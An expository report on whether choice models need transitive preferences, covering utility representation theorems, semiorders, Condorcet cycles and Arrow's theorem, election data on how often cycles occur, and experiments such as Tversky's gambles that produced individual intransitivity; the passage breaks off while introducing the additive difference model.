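# Do Choice Models Need Transitive Preferences, and What Does It Cost to Do Without Them?

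## What are transitive preferences, and what do they give a choice model?

A choice model is a formal description of how people pick among options such as lunches, jobs, bets or election candidates. Economists, psychologists and decision theorists usually build these models on preferences and assume that the preferences are transitive: a person who likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, also likes A at least as well as C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) called this condition the cornerstone of theories of how people should choose and of how they do choose, but he also produced reliable violations of it.

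### Preferences as a list of answers

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as her answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options, she answers that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. If her options for lunch are soup, salad and pie, there are three pairs, and her preference relation is the list of her three answers, which does not include how strongly she feels.

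In this report, x ≻ y means she strictly prefers x to y, x ∼ y means she is indifferent between them, and x ≽ y means x is at least as good as y for her, which covers both cases.

Her preference relation is complete if it compares every pair, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always imply x ≽ z. If she prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, transitivity requires her to prefer soup to pie. If she prefers pie to soup instead, her preferences form a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. A relation with no cycles of any length is acyclic. *Binary relations and preference modelling* (Bouyssou and Vincke, 2007) calls a complete and transitive relation a weak order, which is a ranking that allows ties, and calls a weak order without ties a total order.

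Completeness is a separate assumption from transitivity, and it is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) mentions a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Most applications still assume completeness, and the argument about transitivity is easiest to follow under the same assumption.

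### From a ranking to a number

Modellers want transitivity mainly because they need it to represent preferences with a utility function. A utility function u gives each option one number, so that x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). By a short theorem, a preference relation on a finite set of options has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive.

To prove it, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If the canteen customer ranks soup above salad and salad above pie, u is 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for pie. Take any two options x and y.

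- Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So x's count takes in all of y's count, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose x ≽ y fails. By completeness, y ≻ x. The argument just given shows that y's count takes in all of x's count, and it also takes in y itself, which x's count leaves out. So u(y) > u(x).

The converse requires even fewer assumptions. Any two numbers can be compared, and "at least as large as" is transitive among numbers, so any relation that ranks options by their scores is complete and transitive.

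The count fails if she prefers soup to salad, salad to pie, and pie to soup. Each dish is then at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2. Equal scores should mean that she is indifferent, but she isn't. No other scoring rule would work either, because it would have to make soup's number larger than salad's, salad's larger than pie's, and pie's larger than soup's.

Osborne and Rubinstein instead prove the theorem in stages. They remove the worst options and score them 1, remove the worst of what remains and score those 2, and so on. Their example is a visitor to a 2,000-seat cinema who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The worst seat scores 1 and the best scores 2,000. Only the order of the scores matters, so 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced with 100, 7 and −4.

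With infinitely many options, transitivity is still necessary for a utility function, but it is sufficient only if the options are countable, meaning they can be listed in a sequence. In the standard counterexample, each option is a pair (x, y), where x is any real number and y is 0 or 1. More x is always better, and y only breaks ties. This is a total order, but no utility function can represent it. The function would have to leave a gap between the values of (x, 0) and (x, 1) for every x, and no two gaps could overlap. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, but, as Bouyssou and Vincke point out, there are not enough fractions for all the real numbers. The extra conditions that guarantee a utility function are technical and have little to do with whether preferences cycle.

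### How much the assumption rules out

A set of n options has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and if ties are excluded, each pair allows two answers. That gives 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible answer patterns but only n! total orders.

| Options | Pairs | Patterns of strict choice | Total orders | Share that are orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
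| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

With three options, the two excluded patterns are the two directions in which a cycle can run. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would look transitive three times out of four, so three options provide only a weak test of transitivity. With ten options, the same person would almost never look transitive. Transitivity is therefore a strong claim about behaviour over many options, and a great many patterns of choice would contradict it.

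### What a model gains

A model with transitive preferences always predicts a choice from a finite menu, because some option has the highest number and nothing on the menu is better. The same numbers work for every smaller menu, since removing options doesn't change the order of the rest. For example, five dishes make 26 different menus of two or more, and five numbers determine the choice from all of them.

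The model also predicts choices that nobody has observed. Suppose the canteen serves five dishes and a researcher happens to have asked the customer about the four pairs of neighbours in her ranking: first against second, second against third, and so on. Those four answers fix the remaining six. Without transitivity the six pairs stay open, and the four answers are compatible with 64 different patterns. (How many comparisons one needs in general is a question about data and computation, and has a less rosy answer when one does not know in advance which dishes are neighbours.)

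There is some evidence that this predictive gain is real and not just a matter of counting. People often choose differently when they face the same pair twice, so models for actual data tend to use choice probabilities, for which transitivity can be weak, moderate or strong. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that she pick A over C at least half the time. The moderate grade requires at least 60%, the smaller of the two shares, and the strong grade requires at least 70%, the larger. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, find that moderately transitive models predict significantly better on choices outside the sample than weakly transitive ones. They also describe a robust class of cases in which people violate the strong grade but satisfy the moderate one. So tightening the assumption improves prediction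 until it conflicts with how people choose. However, they compare only grades of transitivity and do not measure how well a model that permits cycles would predict.

A utility function also makes preferences shorter to describe, because it replaces the answers for all 1,999,000 pairs of the cinema's 2,000 seats with 2,000 numbers. It turns choice into maximizing a function, possibly under a budget or some other constraint, and economists have good tools for that. Models without utility functions typically assign numbers to pairs of options instead.

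### What survives if one only forbids cycles

One of these gains, a best option in every finite menu, needs much less than transitivity. Every finite menu has a best option, meaning one to which no other is strictly preferred, exactly when strict preference has no cycles. Suppose that every dish on a finite menu had another dish strictly preferred to it. If you started at any dish and kept moving to a preferred one, you would eventually return to a dish you had already visited, because the menu is finite, and that would be a cycle. So without cycles, at least one dish must be best. Bouyssou and Vincke credit this result to the economist Amartya Sen. The converse also holds, because if there is a cycle, a menu made up of just its members has no best option.

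Ruling out cycles of strict preference does not guarantee a utility function. Suppose a customer prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, but is indifferent between soup and pie. She has no strict cycle, but no utility function can represent her preferences, because soup would need a higher utility than salad, and salad a higher utility than pie, while soup and pie would need equal utilities. Her choices are also a little strange. If the menu has only soup and pie, she would accept either. If salad is added, she would no longer accept pie, because she prefers salad to it, even though she wouldn't choose the salad when soup is available.

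One can still attach numbers to acyclic preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a relation on a finite set is acyclic exactly when the options can be given scores u such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a threshold, which may differ from pair to pair. If soup, salad and pie score 3, 2 and 1, a lead of one point must be enough for soup to beat salad, while a lead of two points must not be enough for soup to beat pie. One number per option is therefore no longer enough to represent the preferences, because the thresholds are needed too. An unbeaten option also doesn't help much when the task is to rank everybody, as in a competitive examination.

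Acyclic and transitive preferences differ only when the customer is indifferent between some options. If the customer has a strict preference in every pair, and prefers soup to salad and salad to pie, then preferring pie to soup would create a cycle. Ruling out cycles therefore means the customer must prefer soup to pie, as transitivity requires.

### Differences too small to notice

Transitivity also looks least plausible for indifference. The economist W. E. Armstrong argued against transitive indifference in 1939, and *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) built a theory for people who cannot perfectly discriminate between utilities. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces Luce's example of a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups. The first contains one cube's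 weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes in the last. She cannot taste the difference between any cup and its neighbour, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

Luce called the resulting structure a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later showed that a strict preference relation on a finite set is a semiorder exactly when there is a utility function u and a fixed threshold δ > 0 such that x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ. With a threshold of half a cube, the drinker is indifferent between cups 0 and 40 and between cups 40 and 80, but prefers cup 0 to cup 80.

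This is a much milder failure of transitivity than a cycle. If x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ, so strict preference remains transitive. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) call a relation quasitransitive if its strict part is transitive, and they recommend this condition to modellers who want to allow only for limits of perception. Every transitive relation is quasitransitive, and every quasitransitive relation is acyclic, so the drinker has a best cup in every finite selection.

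Even the fine ranking can be recovered. Cups 0 and 40 taste alike, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 80 and does not prefer cup 40 to cup 80, so cup 0 ranks above cup 40. Bouyssou and Vincke note that such indirect comparisons rank all the options exactly when the relation is a semiorder. The drawback of a semiorder is that the familiar models that add up values across several criteria, or average them over uncertain outcomes, rely heavily on transitive indifference and are not simple to rebuild without it.

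One can therefore read the standard model as an approximation. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* calls it a "mathematical idealization" in which the just-noticeable difference is zero. That description seems fair for sugar in coffee, and it suggests that intransitive indifference alone is a minor problem for a modeller. A strict cycle is more serious because no just-noticeable difference, however large, can produce one.

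### Three senses of "must"

The claim that preferences must be transitive can mean that rationality requires transitivity, that people's preferences are in fact transitive, or that a model is of little use without it. These claims are largely independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that examples of people with cyclic preferences do not settle what an ideally rational person would prefer, and that economists in particular have a strong tradition of treating full transitivity as a condition of rationality. An assumption that is false of many people may still be worth keeping in a model if the model predicts well.

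In an informal survey, Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages in pairs, 36 questions in all, and by April 2018 they had about 1,300 sets of answers. Only 15% of the sets contained no violations of transitivity. The median respondent violated it in 6 of the 84 possible triples, compared with about 44 for someone choosing at random among the three possible answers to each question. A quarter of the respondents violated transitivity on a triple in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Nearly everyone said those two were equally good, but many ranked them differently against the third package.

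Taken at face value, the factual claim fails for most of these people, but the tally includes violations that involve indifference, and the Paris triple reflects the wording of the options at least as much as any settled taste. The same paper reports that people tend to be embarrassed when someone points out an intransitivity in their answers, and to change them, which is some evidence that they accept transitivity as a standard. Most respondents' answers were also far closer to a ranking than to random choice, so a model that assigned each person a ranking might still predict their choices fairly well.

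The sections below first take up the factual sense, starting with groups, whose preferences can cycle even when every member is consistent. They then cover what rationality demands, and what theory, data and advice lose when a model lets preferences cycle.

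## Why can a group's preferences cycle when no member's do?

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a total order. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, published the classic example in 1785. It has three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 ranks A first, B second and C third, or ABC for short.
- Voter 2 ranks them BCA.
- Voter 3 ranks them CAB.

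Suppose they vote on each pair, and each vote is decided two to one. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Transitivity would require A to beat C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. A cycle like this in majority preference is called a Condorcet cycle.

A group's preferences can cycle because each majority is made up of different voters. Only voter 1 is in both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C, so only voter 1 has to prefer A to C. Voters 2 and 3 are each in just one of those majorities, so they can consistently prefer C to A.

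An option that beats every other option in pairwise votes is a Condorcet winner, and this group has none. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, each voter has a best option, but whatever the group picks, a majority prefers something else. The outcome can then depend on the order of voting. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner up against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. The option introduced last wins each time, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the result.

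### How large the majorities in a cycle can be

The members' transitivity does limit the group's votes. Let p(X,Y) be the share of voters who prefer X to Y. If every voter has a total order, the shares obey the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

To prove it, take a single voter and count each term as 1 if she has that preference and 0 if she doesn't. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C, and the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If she lacks one of the first two preferences, those two terms add up to at most 1, and subtracting the last term cannot raise the total. The inequality therefore holds for each voter. The group's shares are averages over its voters, so it holds for the group too. For example, if 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, at least 20% must prefer A to C. (The same inequality can test a single person whose choices vary from one occasion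 to the next.)

Since there are no ties, p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), and the inequality becomes

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

Three shares that add up to at most 2 cannot all exceed two thirds. In Condorcet's example, each share is exactly two thirds. Majorities of 60%, 60% and 80% could form a cycle, but three majorities of 70% could not.

The majorities in a cycle can be larger when the cycle is longer. A voter with a total order must disagree with at least one link of any cycle, so the shares of voters who agree with each link in a cycle of n options add up to at most n − 1, and they cannot all exceed (n − 1)/n. This limit is 75% for four options and 90% for ten. If a committee required more than two thirds of the votes to prefer one option to another, its preferences could not cycle among three options, but they could among four.

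### Any pattern of majorities is possible

There is no similar limit on which option wins each pair. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that any pattern of pairwise majorities can arise from voters with total orders. To see why, suppose there are five options and we want X to beat Y. We add one voter who ranks them XYPQR and another who ranks them RQPXY. Both prefer X to Y, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Adding two such voters for each pair produces any pattern without ties, using n(n − 1) voters for n options. If we want a pair to tie, we leave out its two voters.

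With ten options, this takes 90 voters, and the winner of each pair gets 46 votes to the loser's 44. One person with a total order can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns of pairwise wins, but 90 such people can produce any of them. So if a modeller knows only which option wins each pair, assuming that voters are transitive doesn't rule out any pattern.

### What Arrow's theorem adds

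Pairwise majority voting is only one way to combine people's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better. He assumed that each individual's preferences are complete and transitive, with ties allowed, and he used no information about how strong they are. He then required five things of the procedure:

- Unrestricted domain: it must work for every combination of individual rankings.
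- Social ordering: its result must always be complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so must the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y may depend only on how its members rank x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be no one person whose strict preferences the group always adopts.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails only the social ordering condition. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) similarly describes any rule that meets the last three conditions as turning some combinations of rankings into cycles.

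Condorcet's three rankings are also used in a standard proof of Arrow's theorem. A set of people is decisive if the group always adopts a strict preference that they all share. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Any decisive set with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the options ABC, the other part BCA, and everyone outside the set CAB. The whole set prefers B to C, so the group must too. If the group ranks A above C, the ABC part has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, then C is at least as good as A, so by transitivity the group ranks B above A, and the BCA part has prevailed against everyone else. Independence and weak Pareto then imply that the part that prevailed on one pair prevails on every pair, so it is itself decisive. Repeating the step shrinks the decisive set to one person, who is a dictator.

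The crucial step of the proof relies on the group's ranking being transitive, so the theorem's importance depends largely on whether a group needs such a ranking. A committee that only has to choose a restaurant has little need for a full ranking, though it still has a problem if every restaurant loses to another. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that it is unreasonable to demand all five conditions. Some even see an advantage in cycles because they can protect minorities. When every option can be defeated by some majority, the losers of one vote may win a later one.

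### How often cycles occur in theory

Each of three voters can rank three options without ties in six ways, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of them produce a cycle. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, one voter must have the ranking ABC, another BCA and the third CAB, and there are six ways to assign them. The opposite cycle needs ACB, CBA and BAC, which gives another six. So if all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%.

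The chance of a cycle rises to about 8.8% as the number of voters grows. It stays far below the 25% chance for one person who tosses a coin for each pair, because no transitive voter can belong to all three majorities in a cycle.

More options make cycles more likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as options are added, again if all rankings are equally likely. The proof divides the options into separate triples, each with an independent chance of a cycle. With three voters and 30 options there are ten such triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) gives a stronger result, that the chance of a single cycle running through every option also tends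 to 1.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, which social choice theorists call impartial culture. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, describe it as a worst-case environment because it makes every contest extremely close. More structured models give lower figures, though the number of options still matters. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, cite simulations in which 15 voters ranked options by distance in a political space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options, but only 59% with 50.

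### How often cycles occur in practice

Large elections produce very few cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) report the newest large count of ranked ballots, for which they looked for Condorcet winners in elections from three countries and in polls from a free online voting service. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale.

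| Data | Source | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | Todd and Volić | 538 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Scottish council elections | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% |
| Australian elections | Todd and Volić | 328 | 0 | 0% |
| Online polls | Todd and Volić | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% |
| National election surveys | Barbaro and Kurella | 253 | 1 | 0.4% |

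The online polls look very different, but most are small. Even the polls that had a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options, and in a small poll a pairwise tie, as well as a cycle, can leave no winner. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found in 2024 that about 17% of polls with at least 10 votes had no Condorcet winner, compared with 2.1% of those with at least 100.

The one cycle in the national surveys, from Peru's 2011 presidential election, is doubtful. It disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups.

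The two American cycles were real, but a few dozen changed ballots would have removed either one. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Counting Condorcet winners misses cycles among the losing candidates. McCune and McCune mention two New York City council primaries from 2021 in which one candidate beat all the others, but some of the losers formed a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella therefore also checked every set of three parties or candidates in their surveys, and found cycles in 5 of 8,099, or 0.06%. Older reviews gave much higher figures. One found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%, but it drew on separately published studies, and researchers are more likely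 to write up an election that has a cycle. The newer counts cover whole sets of elections, so they are better evidence of how often cycles occur.

### Why single-peaked opinion prevents cycles

The usual explanation for the low rate is that voters' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the options can be placed on one line, such as from left to right, so that each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in the 1940s.

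If A, B and C stand in that order on the line, nobody ranks B last, which excludes ACB and CAB. If a majority prefers A to B, everyone in that majority must therefore rank the options ABC. The same majority also prefers A to C, so C cannot beat A to complete the cycle. The same argument with A and C swapped rules out a cycle in the other direction.

With any number of options and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone to the left, who form a majority, and against any option to its left, it gets those of the median voter and everyone to the right. This result does not apply to Condorcet's example because A, B and C each come last in someone's ranking, so none of them can be the middle option. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, suggests checking this as an exercise.

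Real voters are not strictly single-peaked. In large surveys almost every possible ranking turns up, and Barbaro and Kurella found that most elections needed two or three dimensions to describe opinion. With several dimensions, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only under a very special symmetry, so theory alone suggests that cycles should be common. They explain the absence of cycles by arguing that the middle option only has to come last less often than the others. In their data from the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 came last among three leading parties for fewer than 20% of respondents. D66 led the conservative VVD by only 342 to 327, and the VVD led the Greens by only 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle, but only 50 of the 938 respondents held the one ranking that favours both reversals, with the Greens first and D66 last.

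Simulations give similar results. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated elections in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. They used American survey data to place voters on a line, made the voters' preferences only approximately single-peaked, and let some voters leave their ballots incomplete. More than 99% of the elections still had a Condorcet winner.

This is good evidence about mass elections with a few well-known candidates, but weaker evidence about committees, which have few members and may face many options that can't be ordered on any familiar scale.

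### Ballots for voters who cycle

So far every voter has had a ranking. Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan philosopher, designed a voting method that did not require one. In *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) note that he accepted cyclic preferences and give the example of Bob, who is often in a hurry. Bob prefers a diner to fast food, and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because in each case the food is worth a slightly longer wait. But the wait at the fancy restaurant is too long compared with fast food, so he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant.

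Bob can vote if the ballot is a table of his preferences between each pair of options, which is all that pairwise majority methods need. In Copeland's method, which closely resembles Llull's, an option gets one point for each rival it beats and usually half a point for a tie. Suppose Bob goes out with two colleagues, one who ranks the restaurant first, the diner second and fast food third, and one who ranks the diner first, the restaurant second and fast food third. The diner beats fast food by three votes to none, and the restaurant beats both the diner and fast food by two to one. The restaurant wins with two points, and the group has a transitive ranking although Bob does not. Without Bob's ballot, the restaurant and the diner would tie.

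Other methods that use only pairwise totals work the same way. They include minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and maximal lotteries, which choose at random with probabilities calculated from the majority margins. The Borda count, which gives points for places in a ranking, can be adapted too, since an option's points from a voter equal the number of rivals the voter ranks below it.

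Instant-runoff voting cannot count Bob's ballot because he has no top option. In each round, it counts every voter's top remaining option, eliminates the option with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the next option on each ballot. A voter with a clear favourite whose other options form a cycle could take part at first, but if her favourite were eliminated, she would have no next option to receive her vote.

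Allowing individual voters to have cyclic preferences has little effect on the group's problem. It makes Arrow's conditions harder to meet, because a procedure must handle cyclic ballots as well as all the transitive ones. And if every voter has the same cycle, weak Pareto alone requires the group to have it too. Using a method that always produces a winner doesn't remove a cycle either. Instant-runoff voting elected Hutchinson in Oakland, although a majority preferred Manigo to him. *The Australian Vote* (2025) attributes this to an impasse in the voters' choices, which exists under any procedure that asks them to rank candidates.

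Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, argue that pairwise majority voting is better than plurality, runoff and ranked-choice voting. The practical obstacle to asking voters about each pair is the length of the ballot, since five candidates would require ten answers. A ranked ballot is a convenient way to collect the votes pairwise voting needs, because voters can rank five candidates with five marks.

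### What a ranked ballot hides

But if Bob must submit a ranking, he has to reverse at least one of his three preferences. Three rankings reverse only one, and whichever he submits, nobody reading it can tell that he reversed anything.

Ranked ballots can give a group a very different result from pairwise ballots. Suppose 300 people all have Bob's preferences. Pairwise ballots would show a unanimous cycle. If everyone ranked the restaurant first, the diner second and fast food third, ranked ballots would show unanimous agreement on that order. If they split evenly among the three rankings, the ballots would show Condorcet's cycle with two-thirds majorities, and would be identical to the ballots of 300 people whose preferences were transitive.

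So ranked ballots cannot provide evidence that individual voters have transitive preferences, because a voter with cyclic preferences has no way to express them. The surveys that Barbaro and Kurella used cannot provide it either, because they converted each respondent's ratings into a ranking, and numerical ratings cannot cycle. Their results, and those of Todd and Volić, concern how often majorities cycle when every voter is assigned a ranking.

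### From the group back to its members

A group cycle is not evidence that any member's preferences cycle, since Condorcet's three voters all have transitive preferences. If a psychologist pools the choices of many participants and finds that most chose A over B, most chose B over C and most chose C over A, the participants may simply disagree with each other. An economist who models a household as a single chooser could misread a cycle in the same way, because the majority preferences of two parents and a child can cycle when their rankings differ. A transitive majority preference doesn't show that the members' preferences are transitive either, as Bob's lunch group demonstrates.

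The sizes of the majorities can show that some members gave cyclic answers. Someone with a total order agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", whereas someone with that cycle agrees with all three. If a share c of the group has the cycle, the three majorities add up to at most 2 + c. If each majority is 70%, they add up to 2.1, so at least 10% of the members must have given cyclic answers. This calculation works only if people answered each pair separately, because rankings can never push the total above 2. Even then, some of the cyclic answers may have been slips.

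## What could make one person's preferences cycle?

A person who scores each option separately and picks the one with the higher score cannot have cyclic preferences, so cycles must come from some other way of choosing. Psychologists and economists have proposed several. In all of them, the person compares the options piece by piece before putting a value on either, so how well an option does depends on what it is compared with. Whether this leads to cycles depends on how the person combines the separate comparisons.

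### Attributes that act as voters

The simplest way to combine comparisons is to count them and pick whichever option is better on more qualities. This is majority voting with qualities in place of voters, so one person's preferences can form Condorcet's cycle. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose among three hypothetical marriage partners.

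| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Partner A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and had to pick one. Seventeen of them chose in a cycle, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as they would if they picked the partner who was better on more traits. Of the other 45, 21 ranked the partners by intelligence.

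May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot represent people's preferences even approximately. His evidence is weak support for such a broad claim, because the choices were hypothetical and nearly three-quarters of the students were transitive. The shared direction of the cycles is also weaker evidence than it seems. A student who meant to rank the partners by intelligence could produce this cycle with one mistake, on A against C, but would have to make two mistakes to produce the opposite cycle.

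Choosing whichever option is better on more qualities can produce a cycle, even when the chosen option is better on eleven qualities out of twelve. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, imagine someone who compares options on twelve qualities, considers them equally important and finds it hard to trade one off against another. This person would find it hard not to choose an option that is better on eleven of the twelve. But suppose there are twelve options, ranked from best to worst as 1 to 12 on the first quality, 2 to 12 and then 1 on the second, 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2 on the third, and so on. Each option is then better than the next on eleven qualities, and option 12 is better than option 1 on eleven.

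A person can also give different weights to the same quality in different comparisons. The psychologists Slovic and MacPhillamy asked people in 1974 to compare options when they knew only two of three scores for each. People gave more weight to a score that they knew for both options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit apply this to three students competing for a scholarship:

- Student X has an A in English and a B in maths.
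- Student Y has an A in history and a B in English.
- Student Z has an A in maths and a B in history.

A person's preferences can cycle if they compare each pair of students by their grades in the one subject the two share. For example, X has an A in English and a B in maths, Y has an A in history and a B in English, and Z has an A in maths and a B in history. The person prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history and Z to X on maths, even though all three students have one A and one B.

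### Ignoring small differences

The coffee drinker who could not taste small differences in sugar had no strict cycle, but ignoring small differences can produce one if a second attribute breaks the ties. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder because the person compares options on one attribute at a time, in order of importance, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then second, but treats small differences as ties.

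His example is an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, she picks the applicant with the higher score. Otherwise she picks the more experienced applicant. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, Ben has 117 and three years, and Cal has 119 and none. The employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal, because each pair's scores are only two points apart and she picks the more experienced applicant. But Cal's score is four points above Ann's, so she prefers Cal to Ann.

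Tversky designed five gambles to test whether he could produce reliable cycles of this kind. Each gamble paid a sum of money with a given probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw each payoff as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could not calculate expected values. The difference in chance between neighbouring gambles is hard to see, while the 25-cent difference in payoff is obvious. Someone who ignores small differences in chance would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so the same person might well prefer e to a.

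Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who chose the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs four times per session, or 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make it harder to remember earlier answers. At the end of each session, each participant played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

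The first participant chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. Tversky found the violations statistically significant at the 5% level for five of them. One participant said he took the higher payoff when the gambles differed only a little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

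Tversky chose these people because they already seemed likely to cycle, so five out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. Later reanalyses also dispute whether even those five cycled. A follow-up is better evidence that the threshold was responsible. Tversky gave 36 other students the original gambles and two altered sets. With the original set, 13 students showed the pattern he had used to select participants. Only 6 did when he doubled the differences in chance, making them harder to ignore, and 8 did when he cut the differences in payoff to ten cents, giving people less reason to go by payoff.

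In another experiment, students chose among college applicants whose profiles showed their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and used their earlier answers to estimate how large a difference in intellectual ability each one ignored. He then gave them profiles spaced to match those estimates. Their majority choices violated transitivity in 31% of triples. He expected 20% if their underlying preferences were transitive and 30% if they used a lexicographic semiorder. One student who saw his own cycles said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

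### Adding up differences

With a lexicographic semiorder, a difference on the main attribute counts for nothing if it is small and decides everything if it is large. Tversky's additive difference model allows for anything in between. To compare x with y, a person takes the difference in subjective value on each attribute, δᵢ = uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ). A function φᵢ turns that difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and the person adds these up:

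v(x,y) = φ₁(δ₁) + φ₂(δ₂) + … + φₙ(δₙ)

The person prefers x to y if the total is positive. Each φᵢ increases with the difference δ, and equal gains and losses have values of equal size and opposite sign, so φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ) and v(x,y) = −v(y,x). A function v with these properties is a strength-of-preference function, which gives a number to each pair of options instead of to each option.

If every φᵢ is linear, meaning φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some weight tᵢ, the total is a score for x minus a score for y. The model then has a utility function, and preferences cannot cycle. Cycles become possible when the functions are curved.

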